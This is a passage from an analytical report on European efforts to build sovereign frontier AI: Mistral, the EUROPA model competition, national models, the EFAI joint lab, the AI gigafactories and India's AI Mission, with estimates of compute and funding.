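The pledge looks like a political declaration rather than a contract. The presidency published the accompanying text as *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), with sections headed "Conditions for success" and "A joint call for action". Press accounts of the four joint projects mention no budgets, deadlines or penalties. ASML's August contract to buy future computing is more binding, because it runs for years without an exit. Agence Europe's *60 major companies join forces to help European AI take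 off* reported an earlier announcement, made at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, when 60 companies, including Mistral, Airbus and Siemens, formed an alliance to make the EU a "global leader" in AI. That precedent is a reason for caution, because European leaders were still discussing how to catch up nearly two years later.

### Favouritism and the spending gap

Critics object that a government which promotes one company by name puts its competitors at a disadvantage. Other French developers, such as LightOn and H Company, also want ministries as customers, and a supplier already installed across the armed forces is hard to replace. France's support for Mistral had drawn criticism earlier, in February 2024, when the company announced a partnership with Microsoft weeks after negotiators had agreed the AI Act. Several members of the European Parliament protested that France had defended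 lighter rules in the name of European independence while Mistral was negotiating with an American company.

Mistral replies that its open-weight models prevent customers from being "locked into a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability". This is a good answer for the models, which a ministry can hand to another contractor, but the compute units still tie buyers to Mistral for about five years. The government can point out that Bpifrance has also invested in H Company and that Macron has proposed reserving computing for European companies in general. However, Macron argued for the gigawatt as a way to keep Mistral competitive.

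The spending gap is a harder problem. Macron's €50 billion over five years is about €10 billion ($11.5 billion) a year for the whole of Europe. Anthropic alone spent nearly that much on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The timetable is also tight, because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build and Macron's deadline is two years away. The finished site would be enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, a scale the leading developers may already have passed.

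Macron said at the summit that Europeans have "no other choice" but to accelerate. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued more narrowly that Europe should concentrate its investment where dependence is most dangerous. Her approach requires a European supplier good enough to keep ministries and factories working if an American one disappears, which Mistral could be without matching American spending. France can probably afford to support such a supplier with private help. Macron's stated aim of winning the race would cost several times what he has asked for.

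## The EU competition to train a European model

The European Commission held a competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, and offered the winner time on public supercomputers, whereas France backed a company that private investors had already chosen. On 19 June 2026, a week after the American order cut off Fable 5, the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn, a Milan company that sells AI to banks and other regulated businesses.

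### The rules and the prize

The European Commission opened the call on 13 February 2026 with EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. According to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the winner would train a model with "a computational capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters" and outperform state-of-the-art systems on a range of relevant tasks. The announcement doesn't specify the tasks or the systems.

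Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), from the Italian computing centre that runs the Leonardo supercomputer, sets out further conditions:

- A private company had to lead the bid, and companies taking part had to be based in the EU and under EU control. Universities could join as partners.
- Applicants needed a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters, and expertise in all 24 official EU languages.
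- The winner has to publish the model's weights and architecture and comply with the EU's AI Act.

The second condition excluded most European developers. Mistral, with its 675-billion-parameter Large 3, was one of the few companies with a large enough model.

The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year. The Commission has not converted this into GPU-hours. EuroHPC JU (2026) lists twelve supercomputers that it has bought, some of them not yet running. The largest in operation, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 H100-class chips, and the others together had perhaps the equivalent of another 15,000 H100s in early 2026. A 2.5% share would be roughly 1,000 chips for a year, or about 8.5 million GPU-hours. That is enough for about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro and about a fortieth of Grok 4's training compute. Renting the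 same chips would cost $13 million to $26 million. The allowance also has to cover experiments and failed runs.

The award is still much larger than that of the previous competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge of 2023–24, in which four start-ups shared €1 million in cash and 8 million hours on the older chips of Leonardo and the Finnish supercomputer LUMI. The winners had 12 months to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. One of them, the Latvian company Tilde, released its 30-billion-parameter model in September 2025, about 15 months after the award.

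### Domyn and its partners

Uljan Sharka founded Domyn in 2016 as iGenius and still runs it. According to 葉 (2026), in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, Domyn's partners in EUROPA are IAIS and IIS, two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. Both institutes also worked on Soofi, a German national model.

Domyn's experience with very large models comes mainly from Colosseum 355B. Domyn says the model was first trained on 11 trillion tokens on Nvidia's cloud, and that the company then trained it on 2 trillion more. The second stage took two months on more than 3,000 H100s, according to NVIDIA's *Continued Pretraining of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Sovereign AI and Regulated Industries*. *Domyn-Small* (2026) describes a small reasoning model that the company trained from scratch, with 10 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens of pretraining. EUROPA combines the harder part of each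 project, because Domyn has promised to train a model of more than 400 billion parameters from scratch.

The company has far more computing power of its own than the EU is lending it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*, reports that Domyn raised about $1.1 billion in August, some 90% of it in loans, to expand a supercomputer in southern Italy, also called Colosseum. The machine has close to 6,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Domyn quotes its speed as 115 exaflops (1.15 × 10^20 operations per second), but the chips reach that speed only in a 4-bit format. In the 16-bit formats common in training, they run at about an eighth of that speed, equal to roughly 14,000 H100s.

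A few months on this machine would therefore add more to EUROPA than the whole prize. But Domyn has to repay its lenders, and it cannot use chips for paying customers while they are training a free model. Stanciuc cites trade reports that put Domyn's recurring revenue in the tens of millions, against a target of €1 billion within three years.

Sharka told Reuters in June that Europe needs less hardware than American spending suggests, because training a frontier model takes far less computing than serving hundreds of millions of chatbot users. This is true of the final training run, but a developer's experiments usually take several times as much computing as that run, whether or not the developer has any users. The Reuters article, Marchandon's *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*, also names Abu Dhabi's G42 among Domyn's backers. The competition's rules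 concern who controls a company, so a minority investor from outside the EU is no obstacle.

### Sixteen months from call to model

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | The Commission opens the competition |
| 13 April 2026 | Applications close |
| May 2026 | Planned date for the result |
| 19 June 2026 | The Commission announces EUROPA as the winner |
| 25 June 2026 | Sharka promises a release within a year |
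| 20 October 2026 | Domyn releases Domyn Edge, a much smaller model |
| 2027 | Expected release of EUROPA |

The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) gives no delivery date, and Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject* noted five days later that nobody had announced one. Sharka's promise would put the release in June 2027 at the latest, 16 months after the call opened. By late October, press reports gave only the year. A release in December 2027 would come 22 months after the call opened.

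Visible progress since the award is modest. Domyn Edge has 4 billion parameters and was trained on Leonardo with 13 trillion tokens, so the company now has experience running a long job on a EuroHPC machine. 葉 also reports that EUROPA will have about 500 billion parameters. In June, Sharka said he expected the first training-data supply agreements with governments within weeks.

Leading developers release models much more often. In 2026 Anthropic took two months between Mythos and Fable 5, and DeepSeek took five between V4 and V4.1-Flash. At those intervals, a developer would release between three and eight models in the 16 months that EUROPA needs for one. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because leading labs also spend many months on each model but work on several at once. A competition with one winner and one year of computing doesn't allow for that overlap. The EU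 also spent four of the 16 months choosing the winner.

### Why a parameter count is a poor target

A developer can meet the 400-billion minimum with very different amounts of training. Suppose two models each have 400 billion parameters and learn from 17 trillion tokens. The first uses every parameter for every token:

6 × 400 × 10^9 × 17 × 10^12 ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The second is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 13 billion parameters for each token:

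6 × 13 × 10^9 × 17 × 10^12 ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The first run takes about 30 times as much computing as the second, yet both models satisfy the rule. The call encourages mixture-of-experts designs, which use a limited budget well but make the total parameter count less informative. The word "equivalent" in the February call might have allowed for the difference, but the Commission did not explain it there, and its June announcement says only that the model will have more than 400 billion parameters.

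Even among models that use all their parameters, a larger model can perform worse than a smaller one. In 2022 DeepMind researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as their earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Because Chinchilla was smaller, they could train it on more than four times as much text, and it did better on nearly every test. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1-Flash likewise beat V4-Pro, which has about three times as many parameters.

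EUROPA could pass 500 billion parameters and still be mediocre, while the Commission wants a model "at the forefront of global AI capabilities". Officials have reasons to like a parameter count, since anyone can check it once the weights are public and it stops an applicant from delivering a small, cheap model. Total size also matters somewhat for a model in 24 languages, because a larger network can store more vocabulary and more facts about each country. Matching the best open-weight model of the day on unpublished tasks in all 24 languages would be a better target. Such a test is harder to design, and the winner would carry more risk because the standard would rise during the project.

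### Apertus, OpenEuroLLM and the national models

When the competition began, European public institutions had already trained several models, all much smaller than EUROPA. The strongest documented one, Apertus, comes from outside the EU. ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Training the larger version took about 6 million GPU-hours on the centre's Alps supercomputer, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips at once. The training data contains 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of the text is not in English.

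The Apertus team took unusual care over copyright. They removed pages from websites that now block AI crawlers, even if the pages were collected before the block. During training they excluded some tokens from the error calculation, which makes the model less likely to memorise long passages and repeat them word for word. On the team's general language tests, the 70-billion version averaged 67.5%, level with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at 67.3% and behind Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B at 69.8%. Both rivals were about a year old by then. Apertus was weaker at mathematics and programming.

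OpenEuroLLM, the EU's own collaboration of about 20 universities, companies and computing centres, began work in February 2025 with a budget of roughly €37 million. It released its first official model, Prelude, 22 months later, in December 2026. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the group trained the model on 1,024 of the Leonardo supercomputer's GPUs and closely followed the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen 3. Prelude is a base model, and OpenEuroLLM warns users that it has had no instruction or safety training. The project's next large training run is for a model with 32 billion parameters.

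National models vary more in how they were built. Germany's economy ministry gave the Soofi project €20 million for the period to July 2026, according to TU Darmstadt's *AI for Europe*. Its first model, Soofi S, was trained on 27 trillion tokens, mainly in German and English, according to Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi*. Poland's digital ministry took the cheaper route with PLLuM, a family of models released in February 2025, whose developers adapted existing Meta and Mistral models to Polish and to the needs of the civil service. A second Polish model, Bielik, also started from a Mistral model, and Bulgaria's BgGPT builds on Google's Gemma.

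| Model trained from scratch | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TildeOpen (Latvia) | September 2025 | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Soofi S (Germany) | 2026 | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 27 trillion | 4.9 × 10^23 |
| Domyn Edge (Italy) | October 2026 | 4 billion | 13 trillion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
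| Prelude (OpenEuroLLM) | December 2026 | 9 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 |

The compute figures use the same rule as above. Apertus used more than three times as much compute as the other four combined, although Switzerland is a small country working alone. Swiss institutions had priority on a large national supercomputer, while the EU projects have to compete for shares of the machines they use.

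### The54's complaint

In autumn 2026, a group of founders and scientists from all 27 EU member states sent an open letter to Europe's heads of government. They call themselves The54, after a plan for one entrepreneur and one scientist per country, though 59 people signed. The signatories include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the economist Philippe Aghion and the heads of the software companies DeepL and Lovable. The letter, *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), is dated 15 October, and Euronews' *Europe’s AI leaders warn the window to compete is closing* (2026) brought it wider attention on 18 November.

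The signatories want simpler regulation, stronger capital markets, flagship research institutions, dedicated AI funding in the EU budget for 2028–2034, and a competitiveness strategy that heads of government review themselves. They call the budget the real deadline because anything it leaves out will have to wait until 2035.

Piotr Sankowski, who directs the IDEAS Research Institute in Warsaw, gave the bluntest version of the signatories' complaint in a 3 December interview, *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (Kostanic, 2026). Sankowski, himself a signatory, blames national silos and research networks that duplicate each other's work.

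European models are not close to the best in the world, but some do well against models of their own size. The Soofi team reports that Soofi S matches or beats international models of comparable size on German and English tests.

Duplication explains less of the gap than the headline suggests. The five models in the table took about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in total, less than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro and about a sixtieth of Grok 4's training compute. Merging them would have produced one respectable open-weight model. Even if all 35 projects had Soofi's €20 million, which many certainly do not, the total would be €700 million ($800 million). That might rent the chips for a single run the size of Grok 4's, with little left for experiments or salaries. Merging projects would make better use of the EU's computing capacity but would not increase it. Kostanic cites Epoch AI's estimate that the EU had about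 5% of the world's AI computing capacity between 2022 and mid-2026, against 72% for the United States.

Several signatories also run technology companies that would gain from the spending they propose. One of them, Octave Klaba of the French cloud company OVHcloud, was more optimistic in June, telling Reuters that falling costs were allowing a "second wave" of model builders.

### The case for small public models

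Most developers of these models do not claim to be racing OpenAI. In *Soofi Announces Model for Industrial AI in Europe*, the project's technical lead, Nicolas Flores-Herr, presents Soofi S as a technical foundation for industry, not "yet another general-purpose chatbot". Some researchers disagree with this approach, including Cyron and Jitsev in *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models*.

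Language coverage is the most familiar argument for training a European model from scratch. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, cuts a Latvian or Maltese word into more pieces if its developers designed it mainly for English. The same document then costs more to process and takes up more of the model's context window. OpenEuroLLM trained its own tokenizer for European languages to reduce this problem. But about 80% of Prelude's training text is still English, because there is not enough good text in the other 35 languages. For a widely spoken language such as Polish, adapting a stronger foreign model is probably better value. The case for training from scratch is stronger for small languages that foreign developers neglect.

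The builders also publish much more than most open-weight developers, who release little beyond the parameters. OpenEuroLLM has released Prelude's training data, code, logs and intermediate versions under a licence that permits commercial use, so a university can repeat the training or trace a fault back to the text that caused it. Sharka has promised that EUROPA will be reproducible too, which would be new in Europe for a model of its size.

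Legal compliance matters most to ministries, hospitals and banks. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A European public body can be more confident in a model like Apertus than in one whose developer is vague about its data sources. Researchers at EPFL and ETH Zurich found in 2025 that excluding sites that block AI crawlers caused almost no loss of general knowledge, although a model trained without the major scientific publishers did worse in biomedicine. EUROPA may face stricter duties than its predecessors, because the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

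The last argument is that the competition trains staff, even if nobody uses the models. Domyn (2026) quotes Sharka saying that expertise, infrastructure and scientific capability are "even more important" than the model itself. A winner who might miss the frontier has an obvious reason to say this, but few Europeans outside the private labs have kept a thousand chips working on one job for weeks, and people can learn to do that only through practice. Fraunhofer IAIS has now taken part in OpenEuroLLM, Soofi and EUROPA. Engineers from these projects are also natural recruits for the joint European lab, which should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

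## Europe's joint research lab and shared computing centres

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the joint lab that may hire EUROPA's engineers. Seven countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, the day of Macron's summit in Paris. The EU is also looking for companies to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres large enough to train very big models. The two plans could support each other, since a lab needs chips and a data centre needs users, but the lab should open well before any gigafactory.

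### Money and machines for EFAI

EFAI combines public computing capacity with private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit lab with private commitments of €800 million over five years. Telecompaper puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion. On these figures, private backers provide most of the cash, while governments mainly contribute time on their supercomputers.

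The only figure for that computing time, 100 million GPU-hours a year, comes from a weaker source, Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026). AI agents write the site's articles, which go online before any person has read them, and this one summarises a report by the French business site FrenchWeb. If the figure is right, it is about twelve times what EUROPA won in the Commission's competition.

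Supplying 100 million GPU-hours would take about 11,400 chips running all year. EuroHPC's supercomputers had the equivalent of roughly 39,000 H100s in early 2026, so EFAI would need nearly 30% of their capacity. Governments will have to add machines or give other researchers less time on the existing ones.

At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, this computing would be worth €650 million to €1.3 billion over five years. The public contribution could therefore be as valuable as the private one, and the total of "over €1 billion" probably leaves out much of the public contribution.

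The seven founding countries produce about two-thirds of the EU's economic output. But the EU treaties require at least nine countries for "enhanced cooperation", a procedure that lets some member states pass EU laws among themselves. The governments presumably set up EFAI by ordinary agreement instead. That spares them a negotiation among all 27 states but gives the lab no automatic claim on the EU budget.

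Piotr Sankowski sits on EFAI's advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). His complaint that none of Europe's 35 national models is competitive was published the day after the launch. It may well be correct, but it is also an argument for the kind of joint project he now advises.

The lab probably grew out of an earlier plan by France, Germany and the Commission. *Frontier AI initiative*, a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes that plan as a public-private non-profit due to launch in the first quarter of 2026. If EFAI is the same project, it launched about nine months late, with five more governments involved. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027, more than a year after the earlier plan's launch date.

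### Whether EFAI will build a frontier model

Published descriptions of the lab's purpose differ. Telecompaper reports that it will work on frontier models to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. The French presidency's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) uses the broader phrase "sovereign AI research" in its title. Hürriyet Daily News describes a collaboration to foster new European start-ups, while Le Fil IA describes a lab for studying new architectures, such as models of the physical world.

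These aims are compatible if EFAI follows the earlier plan. CFG describes a lab that would invent new methods, scale up the ones that worked and hand the resulting companies to investors once "private capital can take over". A frontier model might then come from one of these companies after it had left the lab.

A world model learns to predict how a physical scene will change. Developers train it on video or sensor readings, often with a record of the actions a person or machine took. A robot could use such a model to compare the likely results of several movements before making one. Language models learn something about the physical world from text, but supporters of world models think text alone is a poor source. European makers of cars, aircraft and factory equipment would be natural customers.

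The computing budget also suggests research rather than a race for the largest model. On H100-class chips at 40% utilisation, a year's allowance of 100 million GPU-hours would yield about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if EFAI used all of it on a single run, it would reach less than a third of Grok 4's training compute. If it used 9.6–22.6% for final runs, the range Denain and Wu found at three companies, its largest model would get 1.4 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro and slightly less than the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024.

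EFAI's cash is also modest. The private commitments average €160 million ($185 million) a year, less than half of what Zhipu spent on research and development in 2025. CFG lists competitive salaries as essential to the plan, but paying a few dozen researchers what leading American labs offer could use up much of the €160 million.

With these resources, looking for a new method makes more sense than copying an established one at a smaller scale. A company under pressure to release its next product has less reason to spend years on an idea that may fail. But an open lab cannot reserve its discoveries for Europe. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built the first major commercial success on it. If EFAI published an equally important idea, American and Chinese labs could test it on far more chips than any European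 company has.

EFAI will also face private competition. Yann LeCun, who signed The54's open letter, left Meta and founded AMI Labs in Paris to develop world models. The company raised about $1 billion from private investors in 2026. The case for public support is therefore strongest for research that investors will not fund, such as ways to check what a model is doing internally. CFG wants EFAI's predecessor to concentrate on this kind of reliability research.

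### From four gigafactories to seven

Large-scale training in Europe would have to happen elsewhere, and the Commission's main plan for it is the gigafactories. When the Commission announced them in February 2025, it wanted four sites, each with around 100,000 of the latest AI chips, about four times as many as in the "AI factories" it was already setting up around public supercomputers. EOC's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, a copy of the announcement, describes the sites as specialised in training very large models.

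| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | The Commission announces four gigafactories |
| April 2025 | It raises the number to as many as five and invites informal proposals |
| June 2025 | It has 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries |
| July 2025 | It proposes to change EuroHPC's legal basis so that EuroHPC can support them |
| January 2026 | EU governments adopt the change |
| 30 July 2026 | The formal call opens for up to seven sites |

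The EU took almost 18 months from announcing the gigafactories to opening the formal call, which is reported in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). On Epoch AI's trend, frontier training compute grows about tenfold in that time. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days, though it did not have to hold a competition first and it used gas turbines while it waited for a full grid connection.

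One gigafactory would still greatly expand what European developers can do. With 100,000 GB300s, the Nvidia chips that Mistral chose, a developer running them at 40% of peak speed could train a model with about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That is well above the total used to train Grok 4. The site would need about 320 megawatts, judging by the power supply at Mistral's data centre near Paris.

However, no developer is likely to have a whole site to itself for 100 days, because the operator has to serve many customers and the Commission wants these to include start-ups and researchers. Two or three very large sites would also be more useful for training a frontier model than seven smaller ones, because long distances slow the exchange of data between chips.

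### Who pays, and for whose chips

The programme's headline value is €30 billion, of which about €1 billion is committed. By contrast, the EU and its member states had committed €10 billion to the smaller AI factories by February 2025, according to Science|Business.

Under rules governments adopted in January 2026, the EU can pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and participating states must at least match its share. If the EU paid the maximum and states only matched it, private investors would have to cover the remaining 66%, as well as the running costs.

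Mistral's loan of €722 million for 13,800 chips implies a price of roughly €52,000 per chip. At that price, the chips for one gigafactory would cost about €5.2 billion, and the €30 billion would equip nearly six. If the €1 billion is EU money and the EU pays its full 17% share, that money would support just under €6 billion of equipment, enough for one site. The other sites would need either money from the EU budget that starts in 2028 or investors willing to accept a smaller public share.

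Investors will want to know who will rent the chips. The leading American labs can fill a site of this size, but renting to them would defeat much of its purpose, and European developers have far smaller budgets. Mistral has dealt with this problem by selling computing years in advance to the same kind of large European companies that a gigafactory would need as customers.

Nearly all the equipment will be American. No European company makes a chip that competes with Nvidia's for training large models, and JUPITER, the largest EuroHPC machine, runs on Nvidia chips. The EU said in a joint trade statement with the United States in August 2025 that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. At the price Mistral paid, that would be enough chips for six or seven gigafactories.

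The sites will therefore give Europe control over who uses the computers, but not over the supply of new ones. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, though never enforced, shows how limits on chip imports could divide a joint project. It would have exempted France, Germany, Italy, Finland and the Netherlands but capped purchases by Poland and Luxembourg. Under a similar rule, two of EFAI's seven founders could not host a large share of its machines.

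### Where the time goes

The law passed in about six months, which is quick for the EU. The member states' ministers can amend the regulation that governs EuroHPC after consulting the European Parliament, without needing its consent. They decide by qualified majority (at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population), so no single state could block the change.

The later decisions involve more bargaining. The Commission holds half the votes on EuroHPC's governing board and the participating states share the other half, and the board tries to reach consensus before it votes. The board can choose at most seven sites, and 16 countries have already proposed one. Every government that helps to pay would like a site at home for the jobs, the tax receipts and the easiest access. The increase from four sites to seven may be a response to strong demand, but it also lets the Commission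 satisfy three more governments.

Companies bargain too. In France, EDF, Orange, Capgemini and five other firms formed a consortium called AION to bid for a site. Etienne Grass of Capgemini, quoted by EDF, called it "a French venture, led collectively, for the benefit of the whole of Europe". Deutsche Telekom, the retail group Schwarz and other German firms failed to agree on a joint proposal in 2025 and went ahead separately.

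A winning consortium then has to wait for some of its public money, because a government's contribution to a private data centre normally counts as state aid and needs the Commission's approval first. The Commission has two months to decide on a simple case once it has a complete file, but the preparatory talks can take much longer. All 27 governments declared in October 2020 that they wanted to build a European cloud together, but the Commission did not approve the main aid package, €1.2 billion from seven of them, until December 2023.

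Nineteen countries are now preparing a similar package for industrial AI. Krempl (2026) reports in *Europe’s billion-euro offensive* that the package should direct more than €10 billion into European technologies. If approval takes as long as it did for the cloud package, the first grants will not arrive until around the end of 2029.

Private funding adds another delay. Banks and investors will not commit until they know the public share, the site and the price of electricity, while governments want private commitments before they pay. The EU previously planned for private companies to pay two-thirds of the cost of deploying Galileo, its satellite navigation system, almost exactly the share it now expects for the gigafactories. The companies argued over who would bear the risk, and the talks collapsed in 2007. The EU then paid for the whole system, which began its first services in December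 2016, eight years late.

JUPITER is a more encouraging case, because public bodies paid for it and a single host country was in charge. EuroHPC chose the German site in June 2022, signed the main contract in October 2023 and opened the machine in September 2025. The process took 39 months, for a computer a quarter the size of a gigafactory. If EuroHPC picks the gigafactory sites in early 2027 and the winners build in two years, the first one will open in early 2029. If it takes 39 months, as JUPITER did, it will open in spring 2030. A consortium that expanded an existing data centre could be faster.

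EFAI should reach decisions more easily with seven members than with 27, provided that its governments do not each have a veto. Suppose each government independently has a 90% chance of accepting a proposal. All seven would accept it 48% of the time (0.9^7), and all 27 would accept it 6% of the time (0.9^27). Real governments agree more often because they negotiate and trade concessions, but the concessions take time and can spoil a good plan. For this reason, CFG advises against deciding by consensus and suggests a board with both technical and political members.

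### The envoy's 12 to 18 months

On 30 November, two days before the Paris summit, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented a blueprint to the Commission. He warned that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). He asked for simpler rules, more investment and faster safety certification for products before they go on sale.

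The proposals mostly concern how quickly European industry can put AI into its products, and catching up in this sense does not require a frontier model. *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap* (Kitson, 2026) describes one of Snabe's ideas, a privately funded centre that would design chips for robots, cars, aircraft and defence equipment, with the first designs due by 2028. These chips would not replace Nvidia's in a gigafactory.

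The envoy's 12 to 18 months look more like a political deadline than a forecast. One published trend does support the general point that waiting is expensive. If the cost of a leading training run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, it will be 3.5 to 6.5 times as high by the end of that period. But the trend has no point after which catching up becomes impossible. Industrial adoption has no obvious cut-off either, because a factory that installs a good system in 2029 will still benefit from it.

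Snabe also has ties to companies that would benefit. He once ran the software company SAP and became chairman of Siemens in 2018. In May 2026 SAP, Siemens and the other companies that later signed the Paris pledge published a joint article calling for more streamlined AI rules, much as the blueprint does. These ties do not make the advice wrong, and the Commission presumably chose Snabe because he knows from experience how long it takes to certify an industrial product.

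Taken literally, the deadline falls between the end of November 2027 and the end of May 2028. By then, EFAI would have been operating for about six to twelve months, and the first gigafactory would probably still be under construction.

### For and against pooling

The financial argument for pooling is that almost no European country can pay for frontier research alone. CFG cites Epoch AI's estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. By that standard even EFAI's seven governments and their private partners fall short, since their billion has to last for years. CFG would like Britain, Canada and Switzerland to join. They would bring researchers and computers, and Switzerland also its experience of training Apertus.

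Supporters of a joint lab often point to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, which has 25 member states and researchers of more than 100 nationalities. The Commission used the same model in February 2025, when it promised a European AI Research Council to pool resources in the same announcement as the gigafactories (European Commission, 2025). The comparison is imperfect because an AI lab can lose researchers to companies that pay several times as much, and its chips are out of date within a few years. CERN's members, by contrast, share a particle collider that no company wants to build and that can stay useful for decades.

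Some members of the Commission may also doubt that Europe needs a frontier model. In September 2026 von der Leyen told the European Parliament, "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology", and argued that Europe could still draw the most value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025, when she had described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. Eleven weeks after the speech, her Commission helped launch EFAI.

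The two positions are easier to reconcile if EFAI's purpose is to maintain expertise. Nicole Lemke of interface, a Berlin think tank, told Soares and Jahangir that Europe does not have to lead in scale. But she thinks it needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep its advantages in applied AI, because skills in building, staffing and evaluating advanced systems reinforce each other. A small joint lab could help maintain that depth even if it never released a leading model.

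Other critics accept the goal but doubt that the EU will achieve it. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe says the EU has taken digital sovereignty more seriously since 2025 but has not effectively reduced its dependence. The Commission published its Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple computing capacity in the EU, only after long delays. Gupta (2026) argues in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* that Brussels meets its targets when it buys something itself or guarantees the market, but misses them when it relies on private money. Gupta is writing about the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, a planned €50 billion investment fund, but JUPITER and Galileo fit the same pattern.

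By that test, EFAI has better prospects than the gigafactories. Its private backers have already committed their €800 million, and it can start on existing public machines. The gigafactories need perhaps €20 billion that investors have not yet committed. The Commission could reduce that risk by building one or two sites first and promising to rent part of their capacity for EFAI and other public users. Most of the 16 countries that proposed a site would then have to wait.

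## The IndiaAI Mission and Sarvam

India's government pays part of the rent on chips that private companies own, whereas the EU wants private consortia to build new data centres for its gigafactories. The Indian programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore over five years, about $1.2 billion. (A crore is 10 million, and a lakh is 100,000.) Its best-known beneficiary is Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up that used subsidised chips to train a 105-billion-parameter model. In November 2026 Sarvam also began selling access to Chinese models, and many Indians asked what the subsidy had been for.

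### The budget and the shared chips

The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024. Computing is the largest item in its budget, at ₹4,563 crore or 44% of the total (Agrawal, 2024, *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute*). The rest funds model development, datasets, courses, start-ups and smaller programmes.

Most of the mission's money is still unspent. According to *India AI Mission* (2026), a budget analysis by the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, the mission spent ₹19 crore in the year to March 2025. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the following year, cut that to ₹800 crore, and set aside ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. By 9 February 2026 the mission had received ₹401 crore, or 3.9% of its five-year budget, according to a parliamentary answer analysed on veda.ng, a personal website.

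The mission buys few chips itself. Cloud companies bid to supply them, and the lowest bid for each type of chip becomes the reference price. Officials often quote about ₹65 per GPU-hour, but veda.ng points out that this is close to the price of entry-level chips. An H100 cost ₹134 (about $1.50) an hour on a one-month contract in May 2025, which is at the bottom of the rental range that Denain and Wu use. The mission then pays up to 40% of the bill for approved users, according to NeGD (2025), a government agency for digital services.

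The size of the shared pool depends on what one counts. PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026), from the government's press office, gives 38,000 GPUs and 1,050 of Google's TPU chips, but these are chips that companies have agreed to supply. When the total stood at about 34,000, Outlook Business reported that only about 17,400 were installed and working. The Economic Times later described a letter from the mission to its suppliers with these figures, which veda.ng reproduces:

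| Stage | GPUs |
|---|---:|
| Committed by suppliers | 33,099 |
| Assigned to approved users | 12,638 |
| In use | 7,418 |

One reason for the low use may be that few Indian companies train large models. An industry executive told Business Standard in July 2026 that about 60% of demand came from start-ups that wanted to run models and another quarter from start-ups adapting them. Such companies often need only a few chips each.

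The government is also acquiring its own machines. It is setting up a secure cluster of 3,000 GPUs for strategic uses and has ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops for a state data centre in Delhi. If that speed refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the Delhi system will match only about 1,100 H100s.

### GPU-hours that do not add up

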